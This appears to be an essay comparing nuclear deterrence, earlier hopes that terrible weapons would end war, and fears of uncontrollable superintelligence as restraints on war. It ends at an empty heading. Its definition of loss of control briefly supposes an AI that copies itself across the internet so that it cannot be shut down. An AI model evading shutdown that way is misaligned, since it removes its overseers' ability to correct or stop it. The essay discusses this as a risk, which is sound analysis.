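# Existential fear as a restraint on war: extinction risk, superintelligence and nuclear deterrence compared

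## What existential fear, deterrence and restraint mean

Existential fear is fear of an outcome that would end humanity or permanently remove its control over its own future. Since the late nineteenth century, some inventors, economists and scientists have argued that this fear, or something close to it, could keep states from going to war. Nuclear weapons gave governments a narrower way to prevent war, the threat of retaliation against an attacker. The wider argument has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers expect AI systems that could escape their builders' control, and the resulting disaster would spread across borders. This raises the questions of whether fear of a catastrophe that spares nobody restrains governments at all, and whether it restrains them better than fear of retaliation by a particular enemy.

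### Deterrence and its neighbours

Deterrence means keeping someone from an act by making them expect to lose more than they gain. *Deterrence by punishment* works through a threat to hurt the attacker afterwards, as when a government promises to bomb the cities of anyone who invades it. *Deterrence by denial* works by making the attack look likely to fail. Underwater mines can deter in this way, because an admiral who expects losses from them has a reason to stay out. In the Crimean War of 1853–56, Russia used mines against the British navy that were supplied by the Nobel family, Swedish industrialists then working in St Petersburg. Peter Nobel (2001) writes in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize* that the British admiral Sir Charles Napier blamed "infernal machines" in the Gulf of Finland for his partial failures there.

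A *second strike* is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked. A submarine hidden at sea can deliver one even after every missile base on land has been destroyed. *Mutual assured destruction* (MAD) exists when each of two states can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, as the United States and the Soviet Union could for much of the Cold War. MAD depends on each side remaining able and willing to retaliate after an attack.

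*Self-deterrence* means holding back because one's own act would harm oneself, however the other side responds. A government may choose not to use a contagious virus as a weapon, for example, because its own citizens would catch the disease. The harm in such cases is often a *shared catastrophe*, a disaster that strikes every party alike, whoever caused it. If smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun over whole continents, harvests would fail for the attacker, the victim and neutral countries.

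A *common threat* is a danger from outside that two rivals both face and neither controls, such as an asteroid on course for the Earth. Neither side can avert it simply by holding back, so if it keeps the peace, it must do so indirectly, by making the rivals need each other or by giving them something more urgent to deal with.

The AI terms are newer and less settled. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. An example would be a single system that could replace nearly any office worker, from tax accountant to weapons designer. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as a system that could out-plan every general staff in the world at once. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as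 far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. *Loss of control* is the outcome in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose aims differ from theirs. This would happen, for example, if such a system copied itself across the internet, so that shutting down its home data centre no longer stopped it.

Loss of control fits two of the earlier definitions at different times. Before anyone has built the system, loss of control is a possible shared catastrophe, because some company or government has to act for it to happen and can refrain. Fear might stop someone from building the system at this stage. Once the system is out of control, it is a common threat, and fear could at best bring former rivals together, perhaps too late.

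### Four ways fear could prevent a war

Fear could hold a government back by four routes, and they differ in what the government has to believe.

| Route | Whom or what the government fears | Act it holds back from | What its leaders must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | A rival's surviving weapons | Attacking that rival | The rival could still strike back after a first blow, and would |
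| Self-deterrence | The effects of its own weapon | Using the weapon | The harm would reach home even if the enemy never replied |
| Common threat | A danger outside both rivals | Fighting each other | The danger is real, and conflict makes it harder to meet |
| Sabotage or attack by rivals | Rivals who would sooner strike than submit | Seeking dominance | Rivals would notice the attempt in time, could stop it and would run the risk |

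A government can aim retaliation at one enemy and promise to withhold it if that enemy behaves, which makes it useful for bargaining. The two catastrophic routes lack this property, since nobody can promise to withhold radioactive fallout. But a threat to retaliate depends on a guess about another government's resolve, whereas fallout would come down regardless of anyone's resolve. Much of the dispute over existential fear is about which of these considerations matters more.

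In the fourth route, the prospect of sabotage or war discourages anyone from seeking a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. One recent proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would make this a deliberate policy. This route is unusual because it creates a danger of its own, since the threat can only restrain the pursuit of dominance if somebody is prepared to attack.

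### Starting a war, racing, and attacking a rival's project

"Restraint" can apply to at least three acts: starting a war, racing to build a dangerous technology, and attacking a rival's project before it succeeds. Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between them, but a fear that discourages one act can have no effect on another or make it more likely.

The clearest case is the Cold War arms race, which fear of nuclear war did not stop. A government that fears retaliation has a reason not to attack but no obvious reason to stop building missiles, and it may want more of them to be sure it can strike back after an attack. In her Nobel lecture, Alva Myrdal, the Swedish disarmament campaigner who shared the 1982 Peace Prize, recalled that General Taylor had advised President-elect Kennedy in 1960 that between 100 and 200 long-range missiles would be enough. Later experts generally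 settled on about 400. The superpowers built far more than either figure. Myrdal thought the surplus made the world less stable, while a defender of the build-up would answer that it protected the deterrent against a surprise attack.

Fear can also drive a race directly. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the proposers of MAIM, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought defeat worse than nuclear war were willing to risk nuclear war. Officials who think a rival's superintelligence worse than one that nobody controls might likewise accept a double-digit chance of losing control to build it first. Their existential fear could be sincere and they could still race, because they would fear a rival's superintelligence more.

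A similar comparison can lead a state to attack a rival's project. A *preventive attack* is one made now because the attacker expects the target to become too strong later, and Rendall and colleagues note that states afraid of a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to it. They doubt that such an attack over AI is likely in the near term, partly because policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence will tend to dismiss it as science fiction. The same disbelief, they add, may lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control. So if leaders came to take superintelligence seriously, they might become more careful about building it but also more willing to bomb a rival's data centres. Greater fear could therefore raise or lower the total risk of war.

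### From Nobel's factories to the 2023 statement on AI

The hope that terrible weapons would end war is older than the atomic bomb. Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite and a lifelong pacifist, shared it. In August 1892 he briefly visited a peace congress in Berne, and soon afterwards he met the Austrian novelist and peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner in Zurich. Peter Nobel, a descendant of Alfred's brother Ludvig, quotes a remark that Alfred is said to have made to her: "My factories may put an end to war sooner than your congresses." Alfred reportedly added that civilised nations would surely recoil from war and send their troops home on the day when two army corps could annihilate each other within one second.

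The remark is second-hand, but he expressed a belief in deterrence throughout his letters to Suttner. He also thought that compulsory armistices would calm nine quarrels in ten, and that joint military action against any nation that broke the peace would prevent war most effectively. The second idea is ordinary deterrence by punishment, carried out by a coalition.

Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker also known as Jean de Bloch and Ivan Bliokh, tried to support this hope with calculations. He spent eight years on the six-volume *The Future of War*, which Eurozine's *Overcoming war* credits with giving impetus to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Bloch set moral arguments aside and began with the rifle. The new magazine rifles fired many times faster than those of 1870 and had a much longer range. Smokeless powder, an early form of which was Nobel's ballistite, had removed the smoke that used to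 hide soldiers from one another. Soldiers would therefore have to dig in. Bloch cited an estimate that 100 men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action as they crossed 300 yards of open ground.

Bloch then argued that if neither army could reach the other, a great war would become a stalemate, and both sides would have to feed and pay millions of men while trade and industry broke down. The war would end in famine, bankruptcy and the collapse of the political order. He meant only war between great powers, not colonial campaigns or frontier wars. He expected the fear to work only after commanders had tried to fight in the old way, suffered dreadful losses and learned from them. When he presented his findings to military men, many accepted many of the facts but not the conclusion that war had become impossible.

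The Nobel Prize's biography *Bertha von Suttner* records that Suttner died on 21 June 1914, while the peace movement was preparing a September congress in Vienna, and that the war ended those plans. The historian Cooper, writing about European pacifism, judges that pacifists were better prophets than propagandists or politicians. They had foreseen the human cost, the economic damage and even the deadlock in the trenches. But most of them, like most socialists, went along with the war once it began. The pacifists had always accepted that a nation might defend itself, and they put that principle ahead of friendships across borders built over 25 years.

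The failure was severe, but it does not count equally against every version of the idea. *The Great War* (Herrmann, 2016) takes as its epigraph Bloch's formula, "War has become impossible, except at the price of suicide." Several governments went to war anyway and came close to destroying themselves. Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary lost their existing political order, much as Bloch had warned. He predicted the fighting well but was wrong to expect restraint, and armies went on attacking trenches for years after the lesson should have been plain. Nobel, however, expected restraint from weapons that could annihilate in a second, and no weapon of 1914 came near that. The war did its damage slowly enough for each government to hope that the other would collapse first. The Diplomat's *Alfred Nobel, Technology, and the End of War* (2021) reports that few people now believe what Nobel believed.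 That seems too strong, given how many governments still rely on nuclear retaliation.

Hydrogen bombs made something like Bloch's condition real. On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a joint declaration at Caxton Hall in London, with Albert Einstein among its eleven signatories. Spaulding (2025), in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, marked the event's seventieth anniversary. The text, Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), differs from Bloch's case in what its signatories asked readers to fear. They wrote that the burning of cities would be one of the minor disasters. Large bombs would also throw radioactive particles into the upper air, which would sink back as deadly dust over areas nobody could predict, and a war with many such bombs might end the human race. They called this possible, not certain. They described a shared catastrophe and addressed their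 readers as members of a species instead of as citizens of one side.

They concluded that states must renounce war itself. A ban on hydrogen bombs would not be enough, because once fighting broke out both sides would start making them, for fear that the other would do so and win. They also worried that "mankind" was too vague a word to frighten anyone, and that people scarcely grasped that they and their own grandchildren were in danger. They did not think the fear governments already had made anyone safer. Dread of a sudden attack, they wrote, kept both sides in "a state of nervous apprehension", and a disarmament agreement would help partly by reducing it.

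On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that the world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; Martin Hellman, a founder of modern cryptography; and professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, argued that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should make the same effort with AI.

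The 2023 statement is more modest than the manifesto. Russell and Einstein told governments what to give up, while the 2023 signatories asked for attention and money and left open whether anyone should stop building AI. *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that their comparison with nuclear war treats AI as a sudden blow, when its harms are more likely to spread through society in uncertain cascades, as a nuclear winter would. It also argues that this kind of all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the statement, but their companies have continued to build more capable systems.

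## How the threat of nuclear retaliation restrains war, and the evidence that it does

A government considering a surprise nuclear attack has to ask how many weapons its victim would have left to retaliate with. Suppose the victim owns 400 long-range missiles, which Alva Myrdal's account says most experts came to think sufficient. An attack that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave 20. If each of those reached a city, the attacker would lose 20 cities, and it is hard to name a political aim that would justify that loss. But if all 400 missiles stood in known places and the attacker could count on hitting every one, it could expect to lose no cities. The number of weapons that would survive therefore matters more than the number a state owns, which is why the nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers.

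A nuclear force that can survive a surprise attack, such as one carried on submarines, also gives leaders time to find out whether a warning is real. Leaders who expect to lose their missiles in such an attack have a reason to launch at the first warning, even a false one. Their rivals know this and so have a reason to strike even sooner. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a formal model in which the temptation to strike first depends on the rival's second-strike capability and on what each side expects the other to do.

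### A threat nobody would want to carry out

If the attack comes anyway, the victim's president has 20 missiles left and a country in ruins. Firing them would not bring anyone back and might provoke another strike on whatever is left. A president who weighed only the consequences might therefore not fire, and an attacker who foresaw this might attack. Deterrence thus depends on a threat that the country making it would have little reason to carry out once attacked.

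This problem is less serious than it looks when the threat is meant to deter an attack on the homeland. The attacker cannot rule out that the victim will retaliate in anger, or that its submarine captains already have orders to, and even a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 cities is an expected loss of two. The threat is much weaker when the stakes are smaller or when it is meant to protect another country. In 1961 French President Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris.

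The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a government that cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still credibly threaten to do something that might start one. It can send soldiers into a contested city or order its navy to stop a rival's ships. After that, a captain who panics or an operator who misreads a radar screen can escalate the crisis further than either government chose. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and the tactic is usually known as brinkmanship. He compared it to two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where the footing is bad, and frighten the other into giving way.

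The political scientist Robert Powell turned the idea into mathematics. In a stripped-down version, let *v* be what a state gains if its rival backs down, let backing down itself be worth zero, and let *L* be the loss from a nuclear war. The state considers a step that has a probability *r* of ending in nuclear war, and it expects the rival to give way otherwise. On average the step pays when

(1 − *r*)*v* − *rL* > 0, which means when *r* < *v* / (*v* + *L*).

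If nuclear war would be 99 times as bad as winning would be good, the limit is a risk of 1 in 100. Deliberate war, with *r* equal to 1, exceeds this limit, but a step with a risk of 1 in 200 does not. A state that cares three times as much about the dispute can accept a risk of nearly 3 in 100, so it should outlast a rival whose limit is 1 in 100. If both sides knew both limits, the less resolved one would give way at once. In practice, each can only guess the other's limit, so both may keep raising the risk, and nuclear war could sometimes begin before either yields.

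On this account, brinkmanship works only if the danger is real, because a step towards the brink wouldn't frighten anyone who knew that both governments fully controlled events. A state that relies on brinkmanship therefore can't make nuclear war impossible without giving up the threat.

### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet crews installing medium-range nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy's advisers considered an air strike and an invasion, but he chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and announced it on 22 October. He also warned that the United States would answer any missile fired from Cuba with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. The blockade was frightening because a Soviet captain might refuse to stop and an American captain might open fire.

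Much of what happened next was outside either leader's control. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane, killing its pilot, on orders from local commanders who had acted without Moscow's approval. The same day another U-2 strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to escort it home. Near the blockade line, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on the Soviet submarine B-59, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to ready the torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The next day Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

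The crisis fits Schelling's account well. Both leaders saw their control slipping and settled within a day, each making concessions. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen reported that the president put the chance of war at between one in three and even. The crisis is weaker evidence that the threat of retaliation produced the settlement, since the United States had roughly eight times as many warheads and far stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean. Khrushchev might have withdrawn for those reasons alone. Fear of retaliation also did not stop him from sending the missiles or Kennedy from confronting him. Rendall and colleagues take the crisis as evidence that a government may risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage.

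Fear of the enemy's weapons is also hard to separate from fear for the world. In his letter of 26 October, Khrushchev warned Kennedy against dooming the world to the catastrophe of thermonuclear war. He also had good reason to fear for Moscow, and both fears were grounds for the same retreat.

### Fighting below the nuclear threshold

If two states can destroy each other, each may conclude that the other will never let a small war become a nuclear one, and small wars may then look safer to start. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested this in the 1960s, and scholars now call it the *stability-instability paradox*. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, trace its history and note that Robert Jervis, who helped develop it, came to doubt it. Jervis reasoned that a challenger can't be sure a small war will stay under control.

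In a later model, which Bailo and Goldsmith describe, Powell let the challenger decide how much conventional force to use. More force improves its chance of winning a limited war but also makes nuclear war more likely. In an invented example with *v* at 1 and *L* at 99 as before, a border raid has a 40 per cent chance of success and a 1-in-1,000 risk of nuclear war, while an invasion has a 90 per cent chance of success and a 1-in-50 risk of nuclear war. Without nuclear weapons, the raid would be worth 0.4 to the challenger and the invasion 0.9, so it would invade. With the nuclear risk, the raid is worth about 0.3 and the invasion about minus 1.1, so it would choose the raid.

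Snyder thinks a state starts a small war because nuclear war seems remote, whereas Powell thinks a weaker state may start one because nuclear war seems a real enough danger to make a stronger enemy hold back its full strength. Powell's example is the Kargil war of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani troops crossed the ceasefire line in Kashmir, and the fighting killed more than a thousand people. India had the larger army but kept its forces on its own side of the line.

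Bailo and Goldsmith show that scholars disagree about why India did so. The political scientist Paul Kapur cites V. P. Malik, then India's army chief, who said the government wanted to win international support. Sumit Ganguly, another scholar of the region, finds this implausible because the Indian public was angry and an election was near. He infers that India feared Pakistan's bomb. Bailo and Goldsmith conclude that the available evidence cannot settle the matter. This is a serious gap because much of the argument for nuclear restraint in South Asia rests on this one decision.

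India and Pakistan came close to war again in 2001–02, and in 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a target at Balakot, inside Pakistan. The fighting of 2025 went further. That April, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck targets across the border on 7 May. Perry World House (2026), an international affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the fighting escalated quickly to include Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. It ended with a ceasefire on 10 May, for which Washington claimed credit, though India disputed this. Fear of retaliation did not stop India from bombing a nuclear-armed state, and India had been more cautious in 1999. That fear may have helped both governments to stop after four days, but the war was short and there was outside pressure to end it, so it could have stopped for other reasons.

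The war in Ukraine shows a different pattern, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. After Russia invaded in February 2022, President Biden ruled out sending American troops to fight, and NATO governments supplied heavier weapons only in cautious stages. Russia did not launch a military attack on the depots in Poland through which the weapons passed. Deterrence theory would predict roughly this restraint between Russia and NATO. Russia's arsenal seems to have protected its invasion from direct intervention, but it did not stop Ukraine from sending troops into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. *Deterrence Without Peace*, a paper in Connecticut College's repository, argues that nuclear weapons made conventional and proxy wars seem normal by turning them into "lesser" wars. However, great powers also fought through proxies before nuclear weapons existed, including in the Spanish Civil War,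 which the paper uses as its baseline.

Systematic tests of the paradox have also produced conflicting results. Bailo and Goldsmith used *synthetic control*, which estimates how much conflict a pair of states would have had without nuclear weapons by combining the records of several partly similar pairs. They applied it to India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States, and only one of the three pairs fitted the paradox. Trager studied how stable the nuclear balance was between states that already had the bomb. He concludes that conventional war is much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. If so, removing that incentive makes conventional war more likely, as the paradox predicts. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Bailo and Goldsmith examined the effect of getting the bomb, while Trager examined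 the effect of a stable nuclear balance.

### Counting wars between nuclear states

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) makes the boldest statistical claim for deterrence. It compared pairs of states across the whole international system, and its estimate implied that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than two states without nuclear weapons. When only one state had nuclear weapons, militarised disputes and war became more likely. Nuclear pairs also took more risks in lesser disputes, as the stability-instability paradox would predict.

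An estimate that large is a warning sign, because when one group in a dataset contains few wars or none, an ordinary regression has almost nothing from which to measure the size of the effect, and the estimate can grow towards infinity. Bell and Miller (2013) reported that their replication of the study uncovered a computational error that had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. In the resulting article, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), they used methods they thought better suited to the data and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars. They also found that these pairs were not more prone to low-level conflict, after accounting for how often the same states had clashed before they had nuclear weapons.

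A finding of "not significantly less likely" is compatible with a real reduction in likelihood. Bailo and Goldsmith count 44 pairs of nuclear states between 1954 and 2010, with 1,115 *pair-years* among them (one pair observed for one year). Suppose that, without nuclear weapons, these pairs would have fought as rarely as distant countries with no quarrel might, say once in every 5,000 pair-years. About 0.2 wars would then be expected in 1,115 pair-years, and there would be an 80 per cent chance of seeing none even if nuclear weapons had no effect. If they were instead bitter rivals who would otherwise have fought once in every 50 pair-years, 22 wars would be expected, and the near-absence of war would be striking. Most of the argument is therefore about what rate of war these pairs should be compared against.

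On Bailo and Goldsmith's conflict scale, nuclear pairs of states average 0.25 and pairs with no nuclear weapons average 0.01. This 25-fold difference is a misleading measure of the weapons' effect, because the non-nuclear group includes many pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, that have little occasion to fight. The nuclear group includes India and Pakistan, with an average of 3.54, and 25 pairs with no recorded conflict, such as Britain and France. Bell and Miller also mention other reasons why nuclear states might stay at peace, including distance and the heavy losses any war between great powers would bring. They leave open the possibility that nuclear weapons deter particular kinds of war, such as wars of conquest.

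States in dangerous regions are the most likely to build nuclear weapons, which can make the weapons appear to cause conflicts that began before them. Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, tried to correct for this by modelling the decision to acquire nuclear weapons separately. They found that nuclear weapons raised a state's diplomatic standing but had little effect on whether it fought. A later check using their data and code reproduced their coefficient for diplomatic recognition exactly, at 0.168 with a standard error of 0.033. This confirms the calculation but does not show whether the correction was adequate.

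The evidence for nuclear deterrence is stronger when researchers ask only how opponents treat a state that has the bomb. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to turn to violence, although crises were about as frequent. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, a reanalysis of Bell and Miller's work, likewise finds that nuclear-armed states are less likely to be the targets of military disputes. Neither finding depends on the few pairs of nuclear-armed states. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, published in February 2026, argues that results have been so mixed because earlier researchers overlooked indirect conflicts. If the bomb shifts violence from direct wars to proxy wars, a study that counts only direct wars would overstate how much the bomb restrains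 violence.

### Was the long peace due to the bomb?

The great powers have not fought a world war since 1945. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) asked whether this "long peace" is unusual enough to need an explanation. He used data on the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Battle deaths ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16,634,907 in the Second World War, according to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), which uses the same data. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, but some gaps lasted as long as 18 years. When the severity and timing of wars vary this much, long stretches without a huge war can occur by chance.

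Clauset therefore compared the record with a *stationary* model, in which the underlying rate and sizes of wars never change, and found the years since 1945 consistent with it. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he explained that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the dates and sizes of wars alone could show that something had changed. Information about who fought and why might make a change detectable sooner.

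A rougher calculation gives a similar answer. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) puts the historical rate of great-power war at about two a century. If such wars arrived at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 would be one in five. The chance would not fall below one in twenty, the usual threshold in statistics, until about 2095. This calculation leaves out the Korean War, which some scholars count as a great-power war because American and Chinese armies fought each other. The peace is too short to prove that nuclear weapons kept it, although this does not show that they failed to.

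The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to preventing a third world war. In his view, the victors of 1945 were broadly satisfied with what they had, remembered the Second World War and expected another large conventional war to be ruinous. Soviet doctrine, he thought, favoured revolution and subversion over a direct attack on the West. Mueller accepted that nuclear weapons made a third world war look worse, but he thought it already looked bad enough. He compared the difference to that between jumping from a fifth-floor window and a fiftieth-floor one.

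Jervis replied that the speed and certainty of the destruction matter as well as its scale. In a conventional war a leader can hope to win first and suffer little, as leaders did in 1914, and the memory of that war did not prevent the next one. Nuclear weapons allow the losing side to destroy the winner within hours, even after its army has collapsed, so winning on the battlefield no longer offers safety. Mueller answered that it took an exceptional figure, Hitler, to start the war in 1939, when almost nobody else in Europe wanted one. I think Jervis is more convincing about how a leader would reason in a crisis. Mueller's doubt about how often anyone was tempted to start a war is harder to resolve, because the bomb and the memory of the Second World War both date from 1945, so their effects are hard to separate.

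### Why the arms competition went on

If retaliation makes attack pointless, a state that can already retaliate should not need more weapons. Jervis and other believers in a "nuclear revolution" therefore expected secure arsenals to reduce competition between the powers. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that competition continued partly because governments never took mutual assured destruction to be permanent. A submarine that is safe today may be easy to find in twenty years, and officials disagree about how many surviving warheads would be enough to deter an attack. Some states also want nuclear weapons to deter a conventional invasion, which takes more than the ability to destroy cities in revenge. For these reasons, the United States invested in more accurate missiles and in tracking Soviet submarines during the later Cold War.

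This explains behaviour that seems irrational under the simple theory. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that advocates of nuclear superiority want to inflict more damage while limiting the damage an enemy can do in return, which depends on delivery systems and targeting as well as the number of warheads. Jervis took the competition as evidence that policymakers had misunderstood their situation, whereas Lieber and Press think policymakers understood it better than the theorists did. Even on their account, no government has been confident enough in a disarming strike to launch one, so mutual vulnerability could have prevented nuclear war while doing little to slow the competition.

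Recent events look more like the world Lieber and Press describe. The New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House attributes the failure to extend it largely to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. In January 2025 President Trump announced a large expansion of missile defence, the "Golden Dome". In March 2026 President Macron said that France would enlarge its arsenal, and in July China carried out its third missile test in the Pacific. Some strategists now worry that AI could help find hidden submarines and mobile launchers. All these governments still rely on the fear of retaliation, but none seems to think its present forces are enough.

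### How long deterrence can last

Rendall argues that nuclear deterrence cannot work forever, because an event with some chance of happening each year will almost certainly happen eventually. He thinks the annual risk of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. In later work on AI, he and his colleagues call eventual failure a "statistical near-certainty".

If the risk of nuclear war is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

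| Annual risk | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years | Years until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 39% | 63% | 99% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% | 693 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.05% | about 693,000 |

The practical meaning of "in the long run" therefore depends almost entirely on the annual risk of nuclear war, which nobody can measure well. The record since the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in 1949 helps only a little. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of getting through those 77 years without a nuclear war would have been about 2 per cent, so a constant risk that high looks unlikely. But the chance would have been 46 per cent at a risk of 1 per cent a year and 93 per cent at 0.1 per cent, so the record is consistent with either.

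The conclusion also assumes that the risk never fades away. If it were 1 per cent this year and fell by a twentieth of its value each year, the total chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 18 per cent. Rendall accepts that radical changes in international politics could bring about such a decline, and he mentions Joseph Nye's point that over eight thousand years humanity may have other concerns, and even colonies in space. But his claim is about deterrence as governments now practise it, and there he has a strong case. Brinkmanship needs a real danger of losing control, so governments that still rely on it will find it hard to push the risk steadily towards zero.

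A failure of deterrence would not necessarily mean extinction. Rendall allows that the next use of nuclear weapons may involve only a few, against military targets, but he considers it implausible that states could keep every nuclear war limited for the rest of history.

He also explains why governments might accept a bargain that ends this badly. The benefits of deterrence, which many believe include a lower risk of conventional war, are immediate, while most of the expected harm falls on people not yet born. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* he adds that the same bargain could appeal to each generation in turn until the war happens. Ordinary people do seem to fear nuclear war. Americans surveyed in 2018 put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50 per cent, and between 75 and 80 per cent of Russians polled in 2015, 2016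 and 2018 thought that a nuclear war with NATO would lead to human extinction. Yet by mid-2022, months after the invasion of Ukraine, Americans named inflation as the country's most serious problem. A British study from the 1980s similarly found that many people thought nuclear war probable in the long run but still regarded deterrence as the best available way to postpone it.

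## Weapons whose use would destroy the user: the doomsday machine and nuclear winter

A threat to retaliate can fail because the attacker doubts that the victim would carry it out. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined a device that would remove this doubt by killing everyone, including its owner. Nobody built it, but two decades later a group of scientists calculated that using the superpowers' existing nuclear weapons might unintentionally have a similar effect.

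### Kahn's doomsday machine

Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*. In it, Kahn supposed that the device would cost $10 billion, less than a quarter of what the United States then spent on defence each year. The device would sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer that monitored hundreds of sensors across the country. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device and destroy all human life. A Soviet leader who ordered an attack would therefore be killing his own people, whatever the American president wanted to do afterwards.

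According to the Hudson Institute, a think tank he later co-founded, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. His machine easily meets the first four criteria. It might even resist accidents, since one stray bomb would not trigger a computer that waited for five explosions, though Kahn set coding errors aside as an important technical problem. But the machine is not controllable, because nobody could intervene once the computer detected five explosions, and a single failure of deterrence would kill everyone.

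Kahn argued that a deterrent has to be judged by what happens when it fails as well as by how often it fails. Suppose an ordinary nuclear war in 1960 would have killed 100 million people, out of a world population of three billion. A doomsday machine would kill everyone, 30 times as many, so counting only those deaths, it would be worth having only if it made war more than 30 times less likely. Anyone who also cares about the generations that would never be born would demand a far greater reduction. Nobody could have shown in advance that the machine would achieve either reduction.

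Kahn also considered using the machine against lesser provocations. The United States would publish a list of forbidden Soviet acts, and the machine's computer would blow up the world if it detected one. He expected the Soviets to build their own machine and publish their own list, and the first item on each list would probably forbid the other side to have a machine. Giving human leaders the switch would not have satisfied him either, because he thought no government would pay billions to give a few individuals such power over the world. He thought most leaders would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or come close to surrender, than buy a doomsday machine.

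According to an article published in Air & Space Forces Magazine before the book came out, Kahn was attacking the comforting belief that the violence of nuclear war would prevent it, which was close to what Alfred Nobel had hoped. Kahn also described a "Homicide Pact Machine", which would make any failure of deterrence end in each side destroying the other. He noted that practical men found this less bizarre than the doomsday machine because they preferred being killed by the other side's weapons to being killed by their own. He thought it was dangerous because it no longer seemed strange.

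The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, nicknamed the "dead hand", which people often confuse with Kahn's machine. It went on duty in 1985. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders who feared an attack could activate it in advance. A small crew in a deep bunker would then launch command rockets only if sensors had registered nuclear explosions and the crew had lost contact with the leadership. The rockets would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Designers considered a fully automatic version, but the system that went on duty relied on the crew to launch the command rockets.

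Perimeter was therefore a way to make a second strike more certain. Its missiles were aimed at an enemy, and Moscow kept the system secret, so it could hardly have frightened Washington. Like missile submarines, it may have eased the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch on an uncertain warning. Whether such a second strike would also have ruined the country that fired it depended on how burning cities affect the atmosphere, which nobody had properly studied when Kahn wrote.

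### From burning cities to failed harvests

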